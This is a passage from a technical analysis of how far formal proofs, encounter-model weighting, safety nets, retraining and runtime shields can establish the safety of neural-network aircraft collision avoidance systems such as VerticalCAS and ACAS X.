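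The 41% figure is the share of level states in which the current advisory is safe (49%), multiplied by 34/40 because the proof leaves out the last six seconds. Multiplying by 2/9, for two of the nine networks, gives 9%.

The coverage statement could read: "If the intruder stays exactly level and the pilot responds at once, the DNC and DND networks never replace a safe advisory with an unsafe instruction while τ is between 6 and 40 seconds. This result does not cover 'clear of conflict', the other seven networks, or any intruder that climbs, descends or turns."

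## Weighting encounters by how aircraft meet, and what regulators ask

A proof for level intruders covers none of the VerticalCAS input space by volume. If encounters are weighted by how often they occur, the same proof could cover more than half, because aircraft spend much of their time in level flight. Aviation authorities already weight encounters this way when they assess collision avoidance systems.

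In the coverage formula, μ then measures the size of a set by the probability that a randomly chosen encounter belongs to it. An encounter that happens twice as often counts twice as much, and one that never happens doesn't count.

### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

The probabilities come from an encounter model, which generates random encounters that resemble those in real airspace. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) traces these models to 1984, when the US research organisation MITRE built one from the records of 12 radar sites. That model described only vertical motion.

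The standard model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sorts encounters by whether each aircraft is level or changing altitude at the start and at the end, and by whether the two cross in altitude. These classes suit aircraft that make a single vertical manoeuvre, which was all the models allowed until 2006. A modelled aircraft could go from level flight into a descent but could not then climb, whereas real radar tracks often contain several manoeuvres.

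MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, removed this limit. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, used nine months of data from more than 120 US radars. A coarse search for aircraft that came close to each other found about 5.2 million candidate encounters. The researchers discarded poor data, pairs in which both aircraft flew visually without air traffic control, formation flights, parallel approaches and encounters in special-use airspace. This left 411,867 encounters.

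The model generates a new encounter in three steps:

1. It draws the altitude layer, the speeds, the initial vertical and turn rates, and the geometry at the closest approach. Linked probability tables, called a Bayesian network, keep these values consistent, so that fast climbs rarely coincide with sharp turns.
2. It updates each aircraft's vertical rate and turn rate every second, with probabilities counted from the radar tracks.
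3. It places the two aircraft so that they normally reach the chosen geometry after 40 seconds.

The researchers tested the model on features it does not represent directly. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.42% of generated encounters and 12.46% of real ones. The match was worse for encounters in which the aircraft were already close together 40 seconds before the closest approach, which made up 0.56% of generated encounters and 0.34% of real ones.

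### How often aircraft fly level

Kochenderfer and colleagues published counts of the higher aircraft's vertical rate for every second of every encounter, and the table converts these counts into shares. The higher aircraft may be either the ownship or the intruder.

| Altitude | Encounters | Within 400 ft/min of level | 400 to 1000 ft/min | Over 1000 ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 3000 ft above ground | 197,960 | 79.6% | 16.9% | 3.5% |
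| 3000 ft above ground to 10,000 ft | 172,266 | 77.9% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 to 18,000 ft | 28,204 | 68.5% | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| 18,000 to 29,000 ft | 7,718 | 55.5% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Above 29,000 ft | 5,719 | 69.8% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| All | 411,867 | 77.6% | 16.0% | 6.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects low altitudes, because 90% of the encounters took place below 10,000 ft. Between 18,000 and 29,000 ft, where many airliners are climbing or descending, the higher aircraft was close to level only a little over half the time.

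By the same counts, a level aircraft has about a 0.35% chance of leaving the level band each second, or 13% over 40 seconds. The higher aircraft therefore stays in the band for the full 40 seconds in about two thirds of encounters, but in only about one third of those between 18,000 and 29,000 ft. By contrast, an intruder in the model behind the VerticalCAS table almost never stays level that long.

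A complete proof for level intruders can't be assumed to cover two thirds of real encounters, because it requires a vertical rate of exactly zero, while the encounter model sets every rate within 400 ft/min of level to zero when it generates a trajectory. An aircraft climbing at 400 ft/min gains 267 ft in 40 seconds, more than twice the vertical limit for an NMAC. The radar data can't show how many aircraft were truly level, because the altitude reports came in 100 ft steps and the researchers smoothed them.

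A proof for every intruder that stays within 400 ft/min of level would cover two thirds of real encounters, or somewhat fewer if it excluded intruders that turn, as the existing proofs do.

### The risk ratio

Regulators are mainly interested in how much a system reduces the risk of collision. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, without the system})} .$$

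Analysts simulate the same encounters with and without the system, then divide the risk with it by the risk without it. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. For TCAS, the 8-fold reduction with one equipped aircraft corresponds to a ratio of about 0.125, and the 62-fold reduction with two corresponds to about 0.016.

The risk per flight hour is the probability of an NMAC per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters per flight hour. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimate one encounter every 48 flight hours, although their counts give one every 45. Most of these encounters would be harmless without a collision avoidance system, but the simulations include them because a system can turn a safe pass into an NMAC.

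Since NMACs are rare, drawing encounters at their natural frequency wastes most of the computing time. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing dangerous encounters more often and giving each a smaller weight. If a geometry appears 100 times as often in the simulation as in real traffic, each NMAC in that geometry counts as one hundredth of an NMAC. In one suggested scheme, about 17% of the simulated encounters would end in an NMAC if neither aircraft took avoiding action.

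A single risk ratio does not distinguish between NMACs that a system fails to prevent and NMACs that it causes. Suppose that 1000 of a million encounters would end in an NMAC without a system. System A fails to prevent 120 of them and causes 5 new ones. System B fails to prevent only 25 but causes 100. Both have a risk ratio of 0.125, although B causes 20 times as many NMACs in encounters that would otherwise have been safe.

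The ratio also shows which kind of coverage matters for risk. Let $D$ be the set of encounters that would end in an NMAC without the system, and $C_D$ the share of $D$, weighted by frequency, in which a proof rules out an NMAC. Let $I$ be the number of NMACs that the system causes, divided by the number that would occur without it. Then

$$RR \le (1 - C_D) + I .$$

If a proof covers 90% of $D$ and $I$ is at most 0.05, the risk ratio is at most 0.15. Coverage measured over all encounters is much less informative. If a proof covers two thirds of them, up to one third might still end in an NMAC, while only a small share would with no system.

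Level intruders may also be less common in $D$ than in encounters generally. Air traffic control usually assigns level aircraft to different altitudes, so a disproportionate share of dangerous encounters probably involves a climbing or descending aircraft. The published vertical-rate counts do not separate dangerous encounters from the rest.

### A bound on the probability of an NMAC

Simulations estimate the risk but cannot guarantee that it stays below a limit. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* calculates an upper limit on the risk that is guaranteed to hold for VerticalCAS. Its networks take the intruder's vertical rate as an input and have five hidden layers of 25 units, so they are not in either of the two sets of networks covered by the proofs described earlier.

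In this study, the intruder accelerates upward at g/8, accelerates downward at g/8 or keeps its vertical rate every second, with equal probability. The pilot of the ownship responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. After "clear of conflict", the ownship accelerates upward or downward at g/3, with a probability of 33% each.

The method divides the inputs into cells and finds the possible advisories in each, as Julian and Kochenderfer did, but then works backwards from τ = 0. Cells that overlap an NMAC at τ = 0 receive a bound of 1. For every earlier cell $c$, the bound is

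$$B(c) = \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in S_i(c,a)} B(c') .$$

Here $A(c)$ contains the advisories that are possible in the cell, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th combination of accelerations, and $S_i(c,a)$ contains the cells that the aircraft could then reach. Suppose only one advisory is possible and two combinations of accelerations are equally likely. The first could lead to cells with bounds of 0.02 and 0.10, and the second to cells with bounds of 0 and 0.04. The method uses the larger bound for each combination, which gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07. The true probability under the model is at most 0.07.

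Cell size largely determines whether the bound is useful. In a test with an intruder descending at 5400 ft/min, the researchers first used small cells only near the boundaries between advisories, which gave an uninformative bound of 1. When they also split cells that could lead to both safe and dangerous cells, the bound fell to 0.0305. A further refinement reduced it to 0.0268, by which time the number of cells had grown from 340,000 to 12 million. The full calculation, with all intruder rates, took about ten days on nine processor cores.

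| Starting states at τ = 40 | Upper bound on the probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| All | 6.05% |
| Both aircraft level | 4.73% |
| Ownship climbing at 3600 ft/min, intruder level | 4.62% |
| Both climbing at 3600 ft/min | 4.37% |

The highest bound occurs when both aircraft are descending, with the ownship about 660 ft above the intruder and catching up with it. Each percentage is the bound for the worst starting state in its group, however rarely that state occurs, rather than an average over real traffic. The study therefore accounts for the probability of events during an encounter, but not for the probability of its starting state.

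It is the only result described so far that gives VerticalCAS networks a guarantee against climbing, descending and vertically manoeuvring intruders. But the guarantee is weak. If the system never gave an instruction, the random accelerations in the same model would give the relative altitude at τ = 0 a standard deviation of about 1,360 ft, and two level aircraft starting at the same altitude would have about a 5.9% probability of an NMAC. The bound for level aircraft is 4.73%, so it guarantees a risk ratio of only about 0.8. The networks may do better, since every approximation in the method raises the bound.

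The result also depends on how realistic the accelerations are. In this model, the probability that an intruder keeps the same vertical rate for 40 seconds is $(1/3)^{40}$, less than one in a billion billion. Steady flight is common in real traffic, but a failure that occurs only when the intruder's rate stays constant would hardly change the bound. The bound also counts an NMAC only at τ = 0, so it doesn't cover two aircraft that stay close horizontally and converge in altitude a few seconds later.

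### Expected risk and certain failures

The best argument for weighting encounters by frequency is that no collision avoidance system removes all risk. An authority choosing between two systems needs to know which will leave fewer collisions in actual traffic. If every possible encounter counted equally, designers might have to remove a failure that would occur once in a thousand years by making the system alert more often in ordinary traffic, which would make pilots trust it less. Julian and Kochenderfer faced this trade-off when they retrained HorizontalCAS to handle slowly turning intruders.

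TCAS shows that an imperfect system can be worth having. Katz and colleagues report that the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transport aircraft fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025. TCAS contributed to this drop, along with better air traffic control and training. Regulators could not have approved it if they had required safety in every conceivable encounter.

The best argument against frequency weighting is that a network's failures are repeatable. The same inputs always produce the same advisory, so the network fails again whenever a fatal geometry recurs and the aircraft respond in the same way. NMACs were rare in Bak and Tran's random simulations of ACAS Xu networks, but a low average rate doesn't protect an aircraft in one of those encounters.

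Such a failure can also become common without any change to the network. Suppose a network always fails in a geometry that makes up one in ten million encounters. The aircraft under air traffic control in the Lincoln Laboratory data flew about 28 million hours a year, which corresponds to roughly 590,000 encounters, so the failure would occur about once every 17 years. If a new arrival route produced this geometry once a week, the network would fail 52 times a year. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that their encounter rate is a national average and that a study of a particular region may need its own rate.

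The researchers removed vertical rates above 5000 ft/min as outliers, although VerticalCAS accepts rates up to 6000 ft/min. Encounters with rates between these two values therefore receive no weight, and a network that always failed in them would score no worse on this measure.

Drones make past traffic a less reliable guide to future encounters. The 2008 data included few if any unmanned aircraft, and Kochenderfer and colleagues expected these to climb and turn at different rates from manned aircraft. Unmanned aircraft may also meet small aeroplanes that fly visually without contact with air traffic control, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a separate model, described in *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008). Weinert, Edwards and colleagues model the small drones themselves in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (2024).

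Developers can update encounter models as traffic changes. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists a second version, from 2018, of the model for aircraft under air traffic control. But there may be too little data for a new type of aircraft, and Katz and colleagues note that modellers then have to rely on expert judgement.

These objections are strong reasons not to rely on a single weighted percentage, but the weights are still useful. The verified set doesn't depend on traffic, so if researchers publish it separately from the weights, an authority can recalculate coverage when a new route opens or drones become more common. Known failures belong in the same publication, however rare. An authority could also limit both the average risk and the risk from the worst starting state, so that a good average can't hide a near-certain collision.

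### What the rules require

By October 2026, European guidance on machine learning and the standards for ACAS X asked for different kinds of evidence.

The European regulator EASA sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applicants must show that a model behaves stably and robustly across its entire operational design domain, including unusual cases. They must also put numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data. Statistical tests alone are not enough. This guidance is not yet binding.

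Read literally, "entire" means 100% coverage, so it would not matter whether coverage is measured by volume or by frequency. Whether a proof is enough then depends on how the applicant describes the operating conditions. A proof for level intruders may be enough if the conditions include only level intruders, but the system would then be of little use in real airspace.

SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 or AS6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still calls it forthcoming in August 2026. The paper describes how researchers have used the standard's objectives to structure a safety argument for ACAS Xu networks. That argument relies on the networks agreeing exactly with the score table, but this agreement does not by itself keep the aircraft apart.

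ACAS X has its own standards, DO-385 for ACAS Xa and DO-386 for ACAS Xu, known in Europe as ED-256 and ED-275. Katz and colleagues explain that such standards describe the operational environment, the required performance and the tests, and also prescribe the decision logic as computer code. A manufacturer therefore mainly has to show that its equipment implements logic whose safety others have already assessed.

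For ACAS Xa, that assessment relied on large numbers of simulated encounters, and the designers also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The main safety measures were the probability of an NMAC and the risk ratio, which is accepted internationally. These results would not automatically apply to a network that replaced the table, because the designers had not assessed that network.

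As far as published descriptions show, none of these documents defines verification coverage over encounters. EASA's guidance specifies where a model must work but gives no formula for the share of encounters that a proof covers. The ACAS X assessments measure average risk, which can be low even if a system always fails in some rare geometry. An applicant with a neural collision avoidance system would probably have to provide both kinds of evidence and propose its own measure of coverage.

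The existing VerticalCAS results would be only a starting point for such an application. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the state spaces in the full ACAS X standards are up to 10,000 times as large as the tables for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.

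## Restricting, repairing or backing up the network

No proof rules out an NMAC between an ownship that follows VerticalCAS networks and an intruder that climbs or descends. Engineers who still want to use such a network could use it only while the intruder is level, retrain it on its known failures, or check its advisories in flight and replace bad ones. All three are much easier if the intruder stays level than if it starts to descend halfway through the encounter.

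### Using the network only while the intruder is level

Restricting the network to level intruders requires a monitor, a program that tracks the intruder and switches to a backup system when it stops flying level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that a simple range check detects any input, such as a relative altitude of 9000 ft, that is outside the range a network was built for. But no input shows whether an intruder will stay level, so the monitor can react only after the intruder has begun to climb or descend.

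Suppose the ownship is level and following "do not climb", the intruder is level 300 ft above it, and τ is 15 seconds. The proof for the DNC network covers this state. The intruder then starts to descend, accelerating at g/8 (about 4 ft/s²). It has lost only 18 ft after three seconds, but after five it has lost 50 ft and is descending at about 1200 ft/min.

Such small changes are hard to detect. In the radar data used to build the US encounter models, altitude was reported in 100 ft steps. At that resolution, the reported altitude might not change for seven seconds, and by then the intruder would be descending at about 1700 ft/min. Finer steps would shorten the delay.

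If the intruder stops accelerating at 1500 ft/min and the ownship stays level, the aircraft are 3 ft apart at τ = 0. A backup that advises DES1500 can prevent this NMAC if the ownship begins to descend within about 9.5 seconds of the intruder starting its descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the monitor has only about 4.5 seconds to detect the change. With 100 ft steps, the backup's advisory could therefore come too late.

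The backup also must choose an advisory without knowing what the intruder will do next. The table shows how far the intruder is above the ownship at τ = 0 for three possible intruder paths; negative values mean it is below. The delay runs from the start of the intruder's descent until the ownship begins to respond, and the pilot does the minimum that the advisory requires. The intruder in the last column accelerates downward for three seconds, then levels off over the next three.

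| Advisory from the backup | Delay | Intruder holds 1500 ft/min | Intruder keeps accelerating | Intruder levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ownship stays level) | – | 3 ft: NMAC | −152 ft | 264 ft |
| DES1500 | 5 s | 214 ft | 59 ft: NMAC | 475 ft |
| DES1500 | 8 s | 139 ft | −16 ft: NMAC | 400 ft |
| DES1500 | 10 s | 89 ft: NMAC | −66 ft: NMAC | 350 ft |
| CL1500 | 5 s | −208 ft | −364 ft | 53 ft: NMAC |
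| CL1500 | 8 s | −133 ft | −289 ft | 128 ft |
| CL1500 | 10 s | −83 ft: NMAC | −239 ft | 178 ft |

With a five-second delay, a descent fails against the intruder that keeps accelerating, and a climb fails against the one that levels off. With an eight-second delay, CL1500 avoids all three intruders, but only if the pilot climbs no faster than necessary. At 2100 ft/min, the ownship would come within 95 ft of the intruder that levels off. The system can correct a wrong choice with a later advisory, but the pilot then needs time to respond again.

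If the network is restricted, the backup therefore needs the proof of safety against manoeuvring intruders that the network lacks. The monitor could switch to the backup earlier, using the network only where the backup could still handle any sudden descent. But the network would then be used mostly in encounters with plenty of time or altitude to spare, when the ownship hardly needs advice.

The restricted system would also be of limited use. Only the DNC and DND networks passed the check for level intruders, and that proof assumes the intruder's vertical rate is exactly zero. A monitor that enforced this strictly would switch the network off at the slightest sensor error. Allowing small vertical rates would avoid this, but the existing proof doesn't cover them, so they would need a separate proof.

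### Retraining on the failures

Teuber and colleagues repaired a network that sets a car's acceleration as it follows another car moving at a constant speed. The network has four hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and takes the distance and relative speed as inputs. It learned by trial and error in simulation. An exhaustive search then showed that about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, and that these actions could end in a crash.

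The researchers retrained the network, starting about 13% of the simulated drives inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds of this, the only remaining failures were at distances below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. The search covered distances up to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200, so the unsafe region lies within about one part in 240,000 of that range. The network is provably safe outside this region for a trip of any length, and an emergency braking system can take over inside it.

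Emergency braking works there because the proof covers only states in which the car still has room to stop. An aircraft has no equivalent manoeuvre that always works. In the example above, either a descent or a climb can cause an NMAC, depending on what the intruder does.

Researchers could try the same kind of repair for level intruders. Teuber and colleagues found about 114,000 counterexample regions in the six unsafe VerticalCAS networks, including 49,428 in the DES1500 network. They do not report retraining the networks on these regions.

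For climbing and descending intruders, no complete map of failures exists, only two published trajectories. Retraining on these might fix them but leave similar failures nearby or create new ones elsewhere. Finding out would require another search. Checking the two-input cruise-control network after retraining took about two minutes, but mapping the failures of an unsafe VerticalCAS network with three varying inputs took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours. A nonzero intruder rate adds a fourth input.

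Another experiment by Teuber and colleagues shows why more random simulation would not fill the gap. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew for 30,000 steps without a crash, but the search found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures required particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind almost never produced. Likewise, encounters drawn from the model behind the VerticalCAS table would rarely include a steady descent.

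Retraining also requires a correct answer for each failure. The cruise-control network could find better actions by trial and error, but the VerticalCAS networks are trained to copy the score table. Researchers can give a failing state more weight in training if the table's advisory there is safe, but otherwise they have to correct the table first. Julian and Kochenderfer changed the HorizontalCAS table by lowering the penalty for alerting, then retrained the networks.

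Some of the known failures may not be real failures, because Teuber and colleagues interpret the advised rates as relative to the intruder. A climb that prevents an NMAC with a descending intruder can then count as an error, and retraining on it would teach the network the wrong advisory. The search therefore has to be repeated with absolute rates before anyone uses its results for training.

Retraining changes the network everywhere, so the existing proofs no longer apply. Repeating the level-flight check for the DNC and DND networks would take only about 20 minutes each, but one of them might fail it after being repaired for descending intruders.

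### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net keeps the network and adds a list of the states where it is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, describes the first version for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS with published code:

1. The researchers train each network on every grid point of the score table. They hold nothing back for testing, because the network only has to memorise a known table.
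2. They run the trained network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. They store each point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is; a worse network only makes the list longer. In the table below, the last row is a calculation for comparison, and the other figures come from the paper. A MiB is about 1.05 MB.

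| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of the best advisory, one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

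The paper compares these totals with a score table of at least 4 GiB and concludes that both systems would fit on current avionics with 512 MB of memory. But the 4 GiB figure comes from work on ACAS Xu, and the full VerticalCAS score table takes only 1.22 GB. The safety net is more than a sixth of that size.

The safety net is also more than six times larger than a plain table of advisories. Earlier systems needed all nine scores at each point because they interpolated between points. The safety net rounds to the nearest point and uses only the best advisory, which fits in one byte. Each stored exception takes about 280 bytes, so errors at 2.23% of points add more than six bytes per grid point on average. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is still slightly larger than the 17.4 MiB needed for a plain table with half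 a byte per advisory.

Compression could matter more for the real systems. The paper estimates that each part of the full ACAS Xu table has about 1.2 billion states, so a plain table would need more than 1 GB per part. Whether a safety net would save memory there depends on how often the networks are wrong, which nobody has measured.

Unlike the proofs for level intruders, the safety net covers all 39 intruder rates in the table. But it reproduces any unsafe advice in the table. The paper calls the system "provably correct" because it treats the table as the specification.

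Rounding is a second problem. Suppose the ownship is level, the intruder is 1130 ft above and descending at 28 ft/s (1680 ft/min), and τ is 40 seconds. If neither aircraft changes its vertical rate, they will be 10 ft apart at τ = 0. The nearest grid point has the intruder 1250 ft above and descending at 27 ft/s, which would leave 170 ft of separation. One second later, the intruder is 1102 ft above, and the nearest altitude in the grid is now 1000 ft. At that grid point, the intruder would end up 53 ft below the ownship.

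The system would thus choose its advisory for an intruder that passes safely above and, one second later, for one that causes an NMAC from slightly below. The altitude grid becomes finer as the aircraft get closer in altitude, so these jumps shrink. The paper leaves a guarantee for states between grid points to future work.

Rounding makes the system easier to verify because it leaves only finitely many possible inputs. A backward search like Bak and Tran's could then test the whole closed loop by running the system on each of them. This would check safety directly, including the effects of any errors in the table.

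### Checking each advisory in flight

A run-time monitor can check the network's advice against a proved control envelope without using the table. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares two ways to do this. In the simpler one, a fallback controller takes over whenever the network chooses an action the envelope forbids. In the other, called shielding, the system picks the network's highest-ranked action among those the envelope allows. For VerticalCAS, this would be the allowed advisory with the highest score. Both methods treat the network as a black box, so they also work for networks too large to verify.

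Shielding could prevent the failures that Teuber and colleagues found for level intruders, such as the reversal from CL1500 to SDES1500 six seconds before an NMAC. A shield would block that reversal, so the ownship could keep climbing. As long as the current advisory is safe, the shield always has at least one allowed choice, which is to keep that advisory. An encounter that starts with "clear of conflict" has no such advisory to keep, so the shield would need another rule for when to issue the first instruction.

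The check is reliable only if the envelope's assumptions about the intruder hold. An envelope that assumes level intruders would accept "do not climb" while an intruder descends onto a level ownship. The envelope by Jeannin and colleagues can use the intruder's measured vertical rate, but assumes that this rate stays constant.

In the encounter with the intruder 300 ft above and 15 seconds left, that assumption delays the response even with perfect sensors. Three seconds after the intruder starts to descend, its current rate would still leave 137 ft of separation at τ = 0, so the monitor accepts "do not climb". After four seconds, the predicted separation is 91 ft, and the monitor blocks the advisory. If the system then advises DES1500 and the pilot takes five seconds to respond, 114 ft of separation remains at τ = 0, provided the intruder stops accelerating at 1500 ft/min. If it keeps accelerating,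 it ends up 41 ft below the ownship, which is an NMAC.

An envelope for manoeuvring intruders, such as one based on the games by Cleaveland and colleagues, would allow for an intruder's manoeuvres in advance. But it would block more advisories in ordinary traffic, and its guarantee holds only if the pilot flies the winning strategy.

A second monitor could check whether the intruder behaves as the envelope assumes. In Prebet and colleagues' shielding method, the safety check applies only while the surroundings match the model. A shield with an envelope for level intruders would therefore stop protecting the ownship as soon as the intruder began to descend, unless another backup took over.

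The fallback may also be unproven. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* falls back on the table, as many engineers probably would. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) instead combines a main controller and a backup that can both make mistakes, and uses checks during the flight in place of a proof about either controller. The researchers tested this on groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, with a backup based on ACAS Xu. All the aircraft flew at a constant speed of 807 ft/s and a constant altitude of 1000 ft, so the test included no climbing or descending intruders.

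### Shields that learn during the encounter

A shield that accounts for every possible intruder manoeuvre may block too many advisories. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with a shield that starts with cautious upper and lower bounds on some unknown properties of the environment and tightens them as measurements come in. The safety proof holds for any valid bounds, so nobody has to repeat it in flight.

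One example is a train that has to stop before a fixed point, although its brakes may be weaker than commanded. At speed $v$ and with a guaranteed deceleration of $b$, it needs $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 20 m/s, a cautious bound of 0.5 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 400 m. If measurements raise the bound to 0.8 m/s², the distance falls to 250 m, so the shield can let the train brake later. The measurements contain noise, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

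The method requires that new information never change the shield's classification of a state from safe to unsafe. This works for lasting properties such as the strength of a train's brakes. In collision avoidance, a shield could learn how quickly the ownship's pilot responds, or correct a constant sensor error.

An intruder's next manoeuvre is harder to learn, because an aircraft that has flown level for 30 seconds may still start to descend in the next second. Its past flight therefore does not justify a tighter bound on its future acceleration, and the shield would still need a fixed limit based on what the aircraft can do or what air traffic rules allow. If that limit is g/8, the shield has to treat every level intruder as if it might begin the descent in the example above.
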